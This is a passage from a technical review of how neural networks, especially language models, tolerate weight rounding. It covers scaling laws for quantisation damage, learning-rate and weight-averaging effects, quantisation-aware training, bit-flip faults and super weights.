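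The correlation may also arise because both quantities change with training time. In all but the smallest models, λ̂ rose smoothly during training, and plotting the number of grid values against the training step gives much the same picture as plotting it against λ̂. Anything else that changes steadily during training, including the effects of a falling learning rate, would also correlate with tolerance.

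The number of grid values also depends on the range of the weights, so if the weights grow during training, the grid needs more values even if the network still tolerates the same step. In a test with random noise, checkpoints with a higher λ̂ mostly tolerated less noise when it was proportional to each weight. The relationship was less clear when the noise had the same absolute size for every weight, and Urdshals and colleagues think this is probably because the size of the weights changed.

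They also excluded checkpoints after step 90,000 because training seemed unstable, and step 90,000 itself for two small models because the rounding procedure failed. Some of the remaining points appear in the plots but were not used in the fits, which makes a high R² easier to reach. The fits were worse when the largest weight set the range.

### What coarse rounding erases first

A more direct test varies how much information a network has to store. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, trained GPT-2 models on integer sequences generated by short arithmetic expressions, and others on random sequences of the same integers. Each arithmetic sequence follows a short rule, but a model can only memorise the random ones. As the grid got coarser, the models lost the ability to reproduce the random sequences far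 sooner than the arithmetic ones.

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) supports the same conclusion. It tracked the compressed size of networks during training and found that this size rose while the networks memorised their data and fell as they began to generalise.

These results are better evidence than the Pythia fits that networks storing less information tolerate coarser grids. But the GPT-2 models may also have differed in how confident their predictions were, and rounding is less likely to change a prediction with a wide margin over the next-best token, however much information the weights hold.

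### Rounded networks and generalisation bounds

A short description limits how much a network can overfit. A code of L bits can name at most 2^L networks. Any one of them, if we fix it in advance, is very unlikely to do much better on a large training set than on new data. When L is small enough compared with the number of examples, this probably holds for all the networks at once, including the one that training picks. For n independent examples and a loss between 0 and B, with probability at least 1 − δ,

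expected loss ≤ training loss + B·√((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

With a million bits, 100 million examples and an error rate as the loss (B = 1), the last term is about 0.06.

Rounding lowers L, but the formula doesn't explain why rounding does so little damage, because it takes the rounded network's training loss as a measured input. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the guarantee covers only the rounded network and may not hold for the original.

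*Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces this use of compression to 2019 work on image classifiers by Wenda Zhou and colleagues. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first bounds better than random guessing for language models. It treated each document as one example, which left so few examples that only extreme compression gave such a bound, and the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

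Lotfi and colleagues counted tokens instead, which let them use models that produce good text. For LLaMA2 models rounded to 2 bits, they proved upper limits on loss of 4.28 bits per token with 7 billion weights, 4.51 with 13 billion and 6.39 with 70 billion. Random guessing gives a loss of 14.97 bits per token. The largest model has the weakest guarantee because its description is about ten times as long as the smallest one's. These limits apply when the next token is drawn afresh after a context from the training data, so they don't cover new documents.

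Finzi and colleagues derived a tighter bound whose main term is C ln V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and C is the description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens. With 20 training tokens per weight, 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, C is about 0.1. Under the bound, the expected loss can exceed the training loss by at most about 1.8 nats. Training loss is around 2 nats and random guessing gives a loss of about 11, so the bound is informative. But it is very loose, since the actual gap is usually tiny.

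Part of the looseness comes from using different codes for networks that behave identically. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) encodes the behaviour instead. If two of three equally likely weight settings behave identically, encoding one of them takes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, but encoding their shared behaviour takes log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. This is degeneracy again, measured by counting grid points. In a version of GPT-2 whose output layer had only two weight values, the paper reports 50,623 weights whose signs could flip in any combination without changing any prediction on 23,735 test contexts. Encoding the behaviour therefore saves 50,623 bits. For one small four-layer model, a similar saving of about 3,200 bits lowered the bound from 0.633 to 0.602 bits per token.

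A larger problem is that, at a fixed bit width, the description grows with the number of weights even if the extra weights learn nothing. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by describing how to train a network instead of listing its weights. The sender and the receiver start with identical copies of an untrained student model, and only the sender has a teacher model. At each step the student generates possible training samples, the teacher picks one, and the sender transmits the choice. The receiver can then repeat the training exactly. A choice takes few bits when the student's predictions are already close to the teacher's, so the length of the description depends on how much the student learns, not on how many weights it has.

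At equal loss, larger models had shorter codes, well below 1 bit per weight for the largest. For models with 20 training tokens per weight, the resulting generalisation bound was tighter than one based on a hypothetical 4-bit rounding that does no damage. The code describes only the student, which approximates the teacher. Producing the message would also take far too long, so Qiu and colleagues only calculate its length.

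Given these lengths, a language model that fails when each weight is rounded to 1 bit may still hold less than 1 bit of information per weight. Its information is spread across combinations of weights, so rounding each weight separately preserves it poorly.

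## How do size and training change a network's tolerance to rounding?

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that the longer they trained a language model, the more its loss rose when they rounded its weights. They suggested that a network stores more information in its weights as it learns, so rounding destroys more. Rounding would then do more harm as developers train models on more data. Later experiments suggest that the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, affects the rise in loss more than the amount of data does.

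### Scaling laws for rounding damage

Kumar and colleagues trained language models with 30 to 220 million weights on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, rounded them with GPTQ, and fitted the rise in loss by

damage = C · D^0.507 · N^(−0.344) · e^(−P/0.591),

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights (leaving out the embeddings), P the number of bits after rounding and C a constant. The fit accounts for 97% of the variation. Round-to-nearest and AWQ gave the same kind of curve with slightly different constants.

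According to the formula, rounding does 4.2 times as much damage to one of these models if it trains on 26 billion tokens instead of 1.5 billion. Removing one bit multiplies the damage by 5.4, so the extra training increases the damage about as much as removing 0.85 of a bit would. Offsetting that increase with size alone would take a model with 67 times as many weights.

Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, studied Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. They took 20 checkpoints of each, saved during the first 206 billion tokens of training, and rounded them to 2, 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ. Damage grew as D^0.53. Their joint formula is

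damage = 0.017 · D^0.525 / (N^0.226 · P^5.50).

The two formulas imply these changes in damage:

| Change | Kumar and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training tokens | × 3.2 | × 3.4 |
| Ten times the weights | × 0.45 | × 0.59 |
| Ten times both | × 1.5 | × 2.0 |
| 4 bits to 3 | × 5.4 | × 4.9 |
| 3 bits to 2 | × 5.4 | × 9.3 |

Larger models tolerate rounding better than smaller ones trained on the same data. This fits Zhou, Cao and colleagues' finding that the middle blocks of larger Qwen3 models amplify errors from earlier blocks less. But developers often train all sizes in a family on similar amounts of data, so the larger models also have fewer training tokens per weight. Under both formulas, the advantage of size disappears, and even reverses, if the data grow in proportion to the model.

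Kumar and colleagues concluded from their formula that, beyond some point, more training makes the rounded model worse. In their fit, the part of the unrounded loss that more data can remove shrinks as B/D^0.497, where B is a constant and D is the number of training tokens, while the damage from rounding grows as D^0.507. Because the two exponents are almost equal, the effects balance roughly where the damage equals the loss that more data could still remove. At 26 billion tokens, that is about 0.12 nats with their constants. Each extra bit moves the balance point to about 5.4 times as many tokens, so at 8 bits nobody would reach it in practice. In their smallest model, which had the most tokens per weight, loss after coarse rounding rose as they added data.

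Extrapolating such formulas is risky. Ouyang and colleagues predicted that rounding a model with 7 billion weights to 4 bits would raise its loss by 0.4 nats if it had been trained on about 13 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on roughly 16 trillion tokens, or 2,000 per weight. When Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues rounded it to about 4 bits with HIGGS, its loss rose by only 0.07. The nearly sixfold gap is large, even though the comparison is uneven because HIGGS rotates the weights before rounding them.

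### Tokens or learning rate?

Comparing Pythia checkpoints can't separate the effect of more data from that of a lower learning rate, because the learning rate fell along a cosine curve during training. Kumar and colleagues used a better design, training a separate model for each amount of data, but they also used cosine schedules, and a longer cosine run has more steps at very low learning rates. They repeated the test on their smallest model with a linear decline and found the same growth in damage. That rules out a peculiarity of the cosine shape, but a longer linear decline also has more steps at low rates.

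A learning-rate schedule called warmup–stable–decay makes the separation easier. The rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of training and falls at the end. Researchers can start a short decay from several points in the constant phase, which gives them finished models with different amounts of training from a single run.

In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) followed six families of open models through training, with models of up to 32 billion weights and training runs of up to 15 trillion tokens. They rounded hundreds of checkpoints to 3 and 4 bits, mostly with GPTQ and one scale for every 128 weights. The clearest case is SmolLM3, Hugging Face's 3-billion-weight model. The damage from rounding rose quickly at the start of training, then stayed nearly level for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate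 was constant. It jumped when the learning rate fell, although the decay covered only a small share of the training data.

They measured damage as a fraction of the unrounded loss. The unrounded loss falls during the decay, so the fraction rises a little even if the absolute damage stays the same. But a 5% fall in loss raises the fraction by only about 5%, far too little to explain the jump.

In the OLMo2 models, rounding damage grew gradually while the learning rate fell slowly along a cosine curve, then sharply during a short, steep final decay. The pattern was less regular in two other families. Amber, a 7-billion-weight model, had a brief spike in loss during training. The unrounded model recovered, but the damage from rounding it to 4 bits rose sharply, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues could not find the cause. In Apertus, the damage was large and fluctuating from the beginning, and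 they suspect numerical problems may be the cause. In both families, damage still increased as the learning rate fell.

Since such models differ in many ways, they also trained their own, with 160 million weights. They held the learning rate constant for up to 100 billion tokens and branched off runs with a decaying rate at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion. After the decay, rounding did about the same damage to all the models, despite an eightfold difference in training data. AWQ and an 8-bit method showed the same link between damage and the learning rate.

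They then repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' original study with models of 70 and 160 million weights. Under a cosine learning-rate schedule, rounding damage again grew with the number of training tokens. Under a comparable warmup–stable–decay schedule, it grew more slowly in the smaller model and did not grow in the larger one. The loss before rounding could also be lower than under the cosine schedule, so the extra tolerance did not require a worse model.

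These results refute the claim that rounding damage must grow as a fixed power of the number of training tokens. The exponent near 0.5 describes particular training schedules, so we can't use it to predict the damage to models trained on 100 trillion tokens. A model can train for trillions of tokens at a constant learning rate with hardly any increase in damage, which also casts doubt on Ouyang and colleagues' idea that low damage is a sign of too little training.

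Training length still has some effect, though. Damage grew in the 70-million-weight model under the new schedule, and it rose slowly during the constant phase of the 160-million-weight run. Under cosine schedules, longer runs also ended with more damage, although the peak learning rate mattered more. The smaller model had more tokens per weight at any given training length, so the amount of data may itself have an effect only when a model has very little capacity left, but two model sizes are not enough to tell.

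### Curvature during the final decay

The trace formula suggests an explanation for the jump, because the expected damage for a given grid step is proportional to the trace of the Hessian. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues estimated the trace during training of their 160-million-weight model. It stayed roughly level while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the learning rate fell, much as the damage did. The largest eigenvalue, which measures curvature in the steepest direction, also rose early in the constant phase, while the others remained small. All the eigenvalues they tracked increased as the learning rate decayed.

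Why should a lower learning rate lead to higher curvature? Consider a single weight at a distance z from the bottom of a valley with curvature h. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes z to

(1 − ηh)z.

If the curvature h is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before, so the weight leaves the valley. At η = 0.003 the limit is 667, and at η = 0.0003 it is 6,667. Lowering the learning rate therefore lets training settle in valleys that were too steep before. Language models are usually trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's step, so the limit applies to a rescaled curvature and these numbers are only illustrative.

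The randomness of training may work in the same direction. It makes the weights jitter, and a higher learning rate makes them jitter more. Jitter with variance σ² in every direction raises the average loss by about (σ²/2)·tr(H), so training favours regions where the trace is small. This effect weakens as the learning rate falls. Ouyang and colleagues had a similar intuition. They saw that weights change a lot between early checkpoints and very little between late ones, and suggested that rounding pushes late weights outside the narrow range in which the network has recently worked. The learning rate largely controls the width of that range.

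Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that in models trained with higher learning rates, rounding moved the weights further from their original values but raised the loss less, because the loss surface around them was flatter. The size of the rounding error therefore does not explain why some models tolerate rounding better than others.

The gradient tends to grow near the end of training, so the experiments also tested whether it caused the damage from rounding. Reducing that growth with a modified optimiser, AdamC, left the damage almost unchanged. The evidence for curvature is stronger, but it is still a correlation, because none of these experiments changed the curvature while keeping the learning rate fixed.

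### Peak learning rate, weight decay and later training

With everything else fixed, a higher peak learning rate reduced the damage from rounding in the 160-million-weight models. Models trained at rates of 0.001 and 0.003 had similar loss before rounding, but the one trained at 0.003 did better after rounding to 4 or 3 bits. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found the same ordering in OLMo2-7B models, which they trained for 250 billion tokens at four learning rates and then for another 50 billion while the rate decayed. A developer who compares learning rates only by loss before rounding could easily pick the model that rounding damages more.

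Rounding damage depends on more than the peak learning rate. In one comparison, a cosine schedule with a much higher peak produced lower unrounded loss and less rounding damage than a warmup–stable–decay schedule. Near the end of training, however, its loss after 3-bit rounding began to rise sharply. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues suspect that the very small learning rates in the last steps caused this rise.

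Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, also helps. Among models with similar loss before rounding, those trained with stronger weight decay degraded less at 3 and 4 bits, but the effect was smaller than that of the learning rate.

After pretraining, developers train a model in further stages, which can increase or reduce the damage from rounding. In SmolLM3 at 3 bits, training on longer texts reduced the damage, and a stage meant to teach reasoning increased it greatly. Fine-tuning on example answers and then on preferences between answers reduced it again. Each stage changed both the data and the training settings, so we can't tell which change was responsible. But the tolerance measured on a base model doesn't carry over to the finished assistant.

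### Averaging the weights

The released SmolLM3 is a weighted average of two checkpoints, 90% from the end of preference training and 10% from the reasoning stage. Rounding to 3 bits damaged it less than either checkpoint. The larger OLMo2 models also average several models that went through the final learning-rate decay on different data, and each average lost less from rounding than any of its components.

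Averaging checkpoints can replace the final learning-rate decay. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-weight model at a constant learning rate, saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, and averaged the latest five. Before rounding, the averaged model performed worse than models trained with a learning-rate decay, but after rounding to 3 bits it outperformed all of them.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, analysed the trade-off behind this. They split the weights at each step into the mean over many imaginary training runs, which shows the real progress, and random noise specific to one run. Averaging old checkpoints cancels some of the noise but brings back weights from before the latest progress. If checkpoint d counts back from the newest and has a share s_d in the average, then

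lag = Σ d·s_d and remaining noise = Σ s_d².

The noise formula gives the fraction of the variance that is left, assuming that the noise in different checkpoints is uncorrelated. For ten checkpoints, 500 steps apart:

| Average | Lag in checkpoints | Lag in steps | Noise variance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest checkpoint only | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Shares falling linearly with age | 3 | 1,500 | 12.7% |
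| Equal shares | 4.5 | 2,250 | 10% |

Wang and colleagues derive the best trade-offs between noise and lag by minimising noise + λ·lag² for different values of λ. In the resulting averages, the checkpoints' shares always fall linearly with age until they reach zero. The two extremes are equal shares for all checkpoints and the newest checkpoint alone.

Which compromise is best depends on the bit width. In OPT-125M, linearly falling shares beat equal shares at 4 bits but lost to them at 2 bits. In the analysis, the error from rounding is proportional to

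(‖average weights‖² + noise) / (2^b − 1)²,

where b is the number of bits and the noise is what remains after averaging. Going from 4 bits to 2 multiplies this error by 25, while the harm from lag before rounding stays the same. At 2 bits it therefore pays to remove as much noise as possible, and at 4 bits it pays to keep more of the recent progress. Wang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, there is a threshold bit width at or below which equal shares are best.

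The explanation is probably incomplete, because in this analysis noise increases the damage from rounding only by making the weights larger, which widens the grid. On an exactly quadratic loss, a random rounding error with mean zero adds the same amount to the loss on average wherever the weights are, so removing noise from the weights without changing the grid would lower the loss before rounding but not the damage. The proof concerns the output error of layers under a simplified GPTQ and doesn't account for changes in the curvature of the loss. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that averaged weights lie in flatter regions, where rounding would do less damage even on the same grid.

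Wang and colleagues also compared averaging with two kinds of learning-rate decay in OPT-1.3B. Averaging gave lower mean perplexity across 4, 3 and 2 bits with both GPTQ and AWQ. The gain was largest at 2 bits, where perplexities are highest and so affect the mean most.

Panferov and colleagues got much less from averaging checkpoints of a 0.5-billion-weight Apertus model. Averaging removed up to 10% of the damage from round-to-nearest and up to 2% of the damage from GPTQ. After a short round of quantisation-aware training, it made no visible difference, so they left it out of their final recipe. They had averaged checkpoints from the decay phase, when the learning rate was falling. Those checkpoints differ less from each other than ones saved while the learning rate is constant, which may be why averaging helped less.

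### Training for tolerance

The methods so far improve tolerance as a side effect. A more direct approach is to add random noise to the weights during training. Like the jitter of ordinary training, noise with variance σ² on each weight adds about (σ²/2)·tr(H) to the average loss. If σ² equals Δ²/12, this matches the trace formula's estimate of the increase in loss from rounding. Training with this noise therefore lowers the expected loss after rounding, as long as the quadratic approximation holds.

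Xia, Pang and Deng (2025), in *Efficiently Training A Flat Neural Network Before It has been Quantizated*, fit the noise to the actual grid. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data), they round the current weights, measure the mean and variance of the errors in each output channel, and draw noise from a bell curve with that mean and variance. They subtract the previous step's noise from each new sample so that the noise averages zero. They use a similar procedure for the activations. They report that vision models trained this way do better after simple rounding than ordinary models after more elaborate rounding. Their method also averages weights at the end, so the noise may not account for all of the improvement.

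Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose loss stays low even at the worst point within a distance ρ, so it mainly flattens the steepest direction. Damage from random rounding errors depends on the average curvature, so the method helps mainly if curvature falls in the other directions too. *Neural Network Quantization by Learning Low-Loss Subspaces* (Protsenko, Kharkevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that several later versions replace the worst-case disturbance with one modelled on rounding.

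Their own method trains two values for every weight. For each batch of data, the network uses a random point between the two, chosen separately for each weight. A penalty pushes the two values at least one grid step apart. After training, they round the midpoint. Rounding moves it by at most half a step, so the rounded weight still lies between the two trained values.

This resembles Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's box, except that training keeps the loss low on average rather than at every point. It also injects noise, since a random point on a segment of length Δ has variance Δ²/12 around the middle. Protsenko and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of quantisation-aware training, and higher in most cases. The resulting weights also work on finer grids without retraining.

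### Weights that swing between grid values

Quantisation-aware training makes some weights jump back and forth between neighbouring grid values. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its input is 1. The correct output is 0.75, and the grid contains only whole numbers. If w is above 0.5, it rounds to 1, the output is too high, and training pushes w down. Once w falls below 0.5, it rounds to 0, the output is too low, and training pushes w back up. The weight hovers around 0.5, and its rounded value keeps switching between 0 and 1.

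Wenshøj, Pepin and Selvan (2025), in *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization*, argue that these oscillations, which engineers usually treat as a nuisance, are the main reason quantisation-aware training works. To test this, they trained networks with unrounded weights but added a penalty that pushes each weight towards the midpoint between two grid values, where the rounding error is largest. The table shows accuracy after rounding for two networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Before rounding, the ordinary versions scored 88.5% (ResNet-18) and 96.1% (Tiny ViT, a small vision transformer).

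| Network and grid | Ordinary training | Quantisation-aware training | Oscillation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 4 bits | 35.6% | 87.7% | 87.1% |
| ResNet-18, 3 bits | 10.3% | 85.7% | 84.9% |
| ResNet-18, three values | 10.0% | 77.0% | 44.6% |
| Tiny ViT, 4 bits | 21.6% | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| Tiny ViT, 3 bits | 11.6% | 88.1% | 88.7% |
| Tiny ViT, three values | 9.4% | 73.5% | 13.5% |

The penalty matches quantisation-aware training at 3 and 4 bits but does much worse with only three allowed values. It also makes the network less dependent on the grid it was trained for. A network adapted to a coarse grid can lose most of its accuracy on a finer one. When Wenshøj and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 3-bit weights and then rounded them to 4 bits, accuracy was 17.4% with quantisation-aware training and 87.6% with the penalty.

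The comparison with ordinary training is less fair. The ordinary networks trained for only 4 to 6 epochs on average, until their accuracy before rounding stopped improving. The networks with the penalty trained for 24 to 108 epochs at 3 and 4 bits, and Wenshøj and colleagues chose when to stop them based on accuracy after rounding. The longer training and the different stopping rule could account for some of the gain. It is also unclear why the penalty works, because the network computes with unrounded weights during training and never undergoes a jump of a full grid step.

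Their results also suggest that training history matters a lot. At 3 bits, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the same images, without any penalty, fell only from 83.3% to 77.8% accuracy, while the one that started from weights pretrained on ImageNet dropped to chance. Each matrix had a single scale, so a few large pretrained weights may have made the grid too coarse for the rest.

### Comparison with quantisation-aware training

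Networks that meet rounded weights throughout training still pay a price that depends on size and data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, trained language models with 74 to 595 million weights on 10 to 100 billion tokens. They measured how much higher the loss was than in models trained at 16 bits. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the gap is proportional to

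D^0.161 · (log₂ G)^0.353 / N^0.359,

where G is the number of weights that share a scale. Ten times the data increases the gap by 45%, compared with a factor of 3.2 in the formula of Kumar and colleagues for rounding after training. Ten times the weights reduces it by 56%. If data and weights both grow tenfold, the gap shrinks by 37%, whereas the damage from rounding afterwards grows by about 45%.

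The learning rate also matters less when the training loss includes the rounding, because the network then depends less on the flatness that a high learning rate produces. In a test with both weights and activations at 4 bits, the gap stayed almost constant for learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.004.

Training a network at reduced precision protects it from further rounding only if the training precision is close to the final precision. Kumar and colleagues trained some models with reduced-precision weights and then rounded them further. These models degraded less than those trained at 16 bits, but the advantage shrank quickly as the gap between the training and final bit widths grew.

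## Where does the tolerance break down?

Rounding rarely produces the weight changes that harm a network most, but errors of the same size can ruin it if someone chooses their signs to do harm. If every weight may move by up to half a grid step, the gradient term of the loss can reach

(Δ/2) Σ |gᵢ|,

when each error has the same sign as the gradient for its weight. With random signs, the term typically has size Δ‖g‖/√12. For d weights with equally large gradients, the chosen errors make it √(3d) times as large, or about 55,000 times for a billion weights. Rounding Llama 3.2 1B to 4 bits gave a gradient term of 0.0009 nats, and 55,000 times that is about 50 nats. Real gradients are unequal and the linear estimate fails long before the loss rises that far, but the gap shows how much the harmlessness of rounding depends on cancellation.

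Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, tested harmful weight changes on a four-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. They took up to 200 small steps, moving every weight in the direction that raised the loss while keeping it within a fixed distance of its trained value. An ordinarily trained network was fragile, so they trained others with one penalty on the worst-case error and another on large weights. The best of these kept about twice as much accuracy as the ordinary network, averaged over the distances tested. Networks trained this way also lost a third as much accuracy as the ordinary one when rounded to 2 bits, which suggests that training against harmful errors can help with typical ones.

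### Flipped bits

A hardware fault or an attack on a computer's memory can flip a bit, which may change a weight much more than rounding does. In a signed 8-bit code, the top bit is worth 128 steps, so flipping it causes an error 256 times the largest rounding error. A flipped bit can change an unrounded weight even more. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit floating-point format, flipping the top exponent bit turns a weight of 0.01 into about 3 × 10³⁶.

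Attackers who can choose which bits to flip need very few flips to ruin a network's accuracy. *BitFlipScope* (2025) recounts an early attack that cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% with 13 flips, and a later one that needed 2 to 24 flips across 11 network designs. Language models are no safer despite their size. Three flips cut the accuracy of an 8-bit version of Llama-3-8B from 67.3% to zero. *SBFA* (2025) found that one flip was often enough to ruin a language model with 8-bit weights, though some cases took up to seven.

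Random flips are usually far less harmful. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) randomly flipped 3 in every 10,000 bits in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, or about 200,000 of 680 million bits. If the weights follow a bell curve and the codes cover ±4 standard deviations, these flips cause a relative weight error of about 8%, close to the 9.5% from rounding to NVFP4. Perplexity stayed near normal in most of the 500 trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst.

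Relative weight error doesn't show how concentrated the errors are. Rounding spreads them over all 85 million weights, while about three quarters of the squared error from the flips falls on roughly 25,000 weights whose top bit changed. Liu and Chen searched several of the ruined models and found single flips that could each reproduce the collapse. In the cases they traced, the damaged weight multiplied the same input channel, whose activations reached about 6 while those of surrounding channels mostly stayed within ±0.2. A weight error of 128 steps with an input of 6 changes the output nearly 8,000 times as much as an error of half a step with an input of 0.2.

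Rotations help here for the same reason they help with outliers in rounding. Spreading one activation of 6 evenly over 768 channels leaves about 0.22 in each, so no single weight has such a large input. Liu and Chen's method mixes the most sensitive channels most thoroughly. They saw no collapse with it in 1,000 random trials on the models they tested, and reproducing one of the original single-bit failures took thousands of bit changes.

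*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) tested random faults in three language models on 13 tasks. Faults did more harm while the model was reading the prompt or producing its first token than they did later. Early blocks corrected some of the errors, which fits the way networks partly counteract rounding errors. In 16-bit numbers, faults in a few exponent bits caused the most severe damage.

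### Single weights that a model depends on

Some language models contain a weight so important that setting it to zero destroys them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, call it a super weight. Their results for Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, show how different it is from other large weights:

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy, seven benchmarks | Perplexity, WikiText-2 |
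|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other largest weights set to zero | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, its main activation restored | 50.09% | 721 |

Some of those 7,000 weights are larger than the super weight, so size alone doesn't make it critical. The super weight lies in an early feed-forward network, in the matrix that adds the network's output to the residual stream. It multiplies an input that is already unusually large, producing an enormous value, known as a massive activation, in one entry of the hidden state. The residual stream then carries that value through later blocks. Removing the super weight reduces the massive activation by 75%.

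*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that normalisation turns the state of a token with a massive activation into a nearly constant vector with few large entries. This lets the token serve as an attention sink, a position that other tokens attend to heavily whatever the text is about. But producing the activation can't be the super weight's only role, because restoring the activation recovered just over 40% of the lost accuracy.

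Removing the super weight from Llama-7B shifts probability towards common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, but without the super weight its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

Rounding usually preserves a super weight that is the largest in its group, because the group's scale is set to fit it, but its neighbours lose precision. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, tracked critical weights in OLMo-1B that were on average 58 times as large as their neighbours. If the largest weight in an NVFP4 block is scaled to 6, 15 neighbours at that ratio would be scaled to about 0.1 and round to zero, which matters much less than losing the large weight.

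Clipping is more dangerous, because it can shrink a super weight severely while barely changing the total squared error. Clipping large weights probably ruined two of the Llama-3 models that Amboage and colleagues tested, and those weights may have included super weights. Yu and colleagues keep the super weight at high precision and clip the other outliers, which lets round-to-nearest work with much larger groups. Most of the models they examined have at most three super weights, and none has more than six, so storing them separately takes almost no extra memory.

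Later work confirmed the effect in some models but left unclear how common it is. Subramanian and colleagues set the published super weights to zero in five models, and perplexity rose from 13 to about 48,000 in OLMo-1B and became too large to measure in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In five other models, including versions of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, they removed only the two largest weights and found no measurable effect. They conclude that not all language models are vulnerable in this way. The result shows that large weights are often dispensable, but they did not search these models for the activation spikes that identify a super weight, so the models may still have critical weights elsewhere.

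The same researchers trained only the 100 largest weights of OLMo-1B on science questions and froze the rest. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to 25.3%, about the level of guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix, accuracy rose to 64.2%, though they ran this comparison only once. When they trained large weights alone, those weights changed by about 8% on average. Rounding to 4 bits causes relative errors of similar size over a whole matrix, but it doesn't push the large weights in a direction chosen by training.

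*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that many open mixture-of-experts models depend heavily on a very small number of their experts.

Massive activations seem to be avoidable, even in large networks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites earlier findings that outlier channels depend on the training settings. In one case, researchers replaced the Adam optimiser and trained a 1.4-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers. A network's weak points may therefore depend partly on its training, as its average tolerance does.

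### Positions where the hidden error explodes

A rounded model can also fail on particular inputs while its average loss hardly changes. Chen and colleagues found positions in ordinary text where the hidden error grew so large that they excluded those positions from their averages. They did this wherever the original and rounded models' hidden states differed in length by more than 50% at any depth. This removed about 0.28% of positions over all the models and texts they tested, but only 0.08% for Qwen3-32B on web pages.

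Counteraction works poorly at these positions. When they were excluded from the averages, it cancelled 50.4% of the relative error that the blocks would otherwise have added. Including them lowered that share to 30.4%, but the average final hidden error rose only from 0.147 to 0.148 of the state's length because they are so rare.

Some of these explosions ruin the next-token prediction, while others barely change it. Even serious failures would have little effect on the average loss. If the loss rose by 5 nats at 0.08% of positions, the average would rise by only 0.004 nats. But at a rate of 0.28%, a 10,000-token answer would contain about 28 such positions, though the rate may differ in text the model writes itself.

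The cause is unclear. Rounding might create or remove a massive activation at these positions. In a state with a massive activation, a few huge entries account for most of the length, so changing them could easily alter the length by more than half. The three failures that Chen and colleagues show in detail all come from school mathematics problems, but three cases are too few to tell whether mathematics is especially vulnerable.

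### Small edits that disappear

Fine-tuning often changes weights by much less than a grid step. Suppose the grid step Δ is 0.01 and fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.0520 to 0.0524. Both values round to 0.05, so the change disappears. If the weight instead rises from 0.0548 to 0.0552, it crosses the midpoint between two grid values, and the rounded weight jumps from 0.05 to 0.06, which is 25 times the change fine-tuning made.

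For a weight at a random place between grid values, the chance that a change of 0.0004 carries it across a midpoint is 0.0004/0.01, or 4%. Since 4% of the weights move by 0.01 and the rest don't move, the average change is still 0.0004. A change spread over many weights can therefore survive rounding. If 4,096 weights with inputs of 1 each rise by 0.0004, the output rises by 1.64 without rounding. With rounding, it rises by 1.64 on average, and the typical deviation is 0.13. But if the change affects only ten weights, there is a 66% chance that none of them moves.

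Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DAQ*, measured such a loss. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, on a small set of dialogues to give it a distinctive style, then rounded its weights to an 8-bit floating-point format. They scored style and general ability from 0 to 2. With one scale per block of weights, the results were:

| Version | Style | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.215 | 1.501 |
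| Fine-tuned, not rounded | 1.709 | 1.438 |
| Scale fitted to the largest weight | 1.081 | 1.491 |
| Scale chosen to minimise weight error | 0.260 to 0.516 | 1.528 to 1.571 |
| Scale chosen to preserve the direction of the edits | 1.571 to 1.718 | 1.377 to 1.404 |

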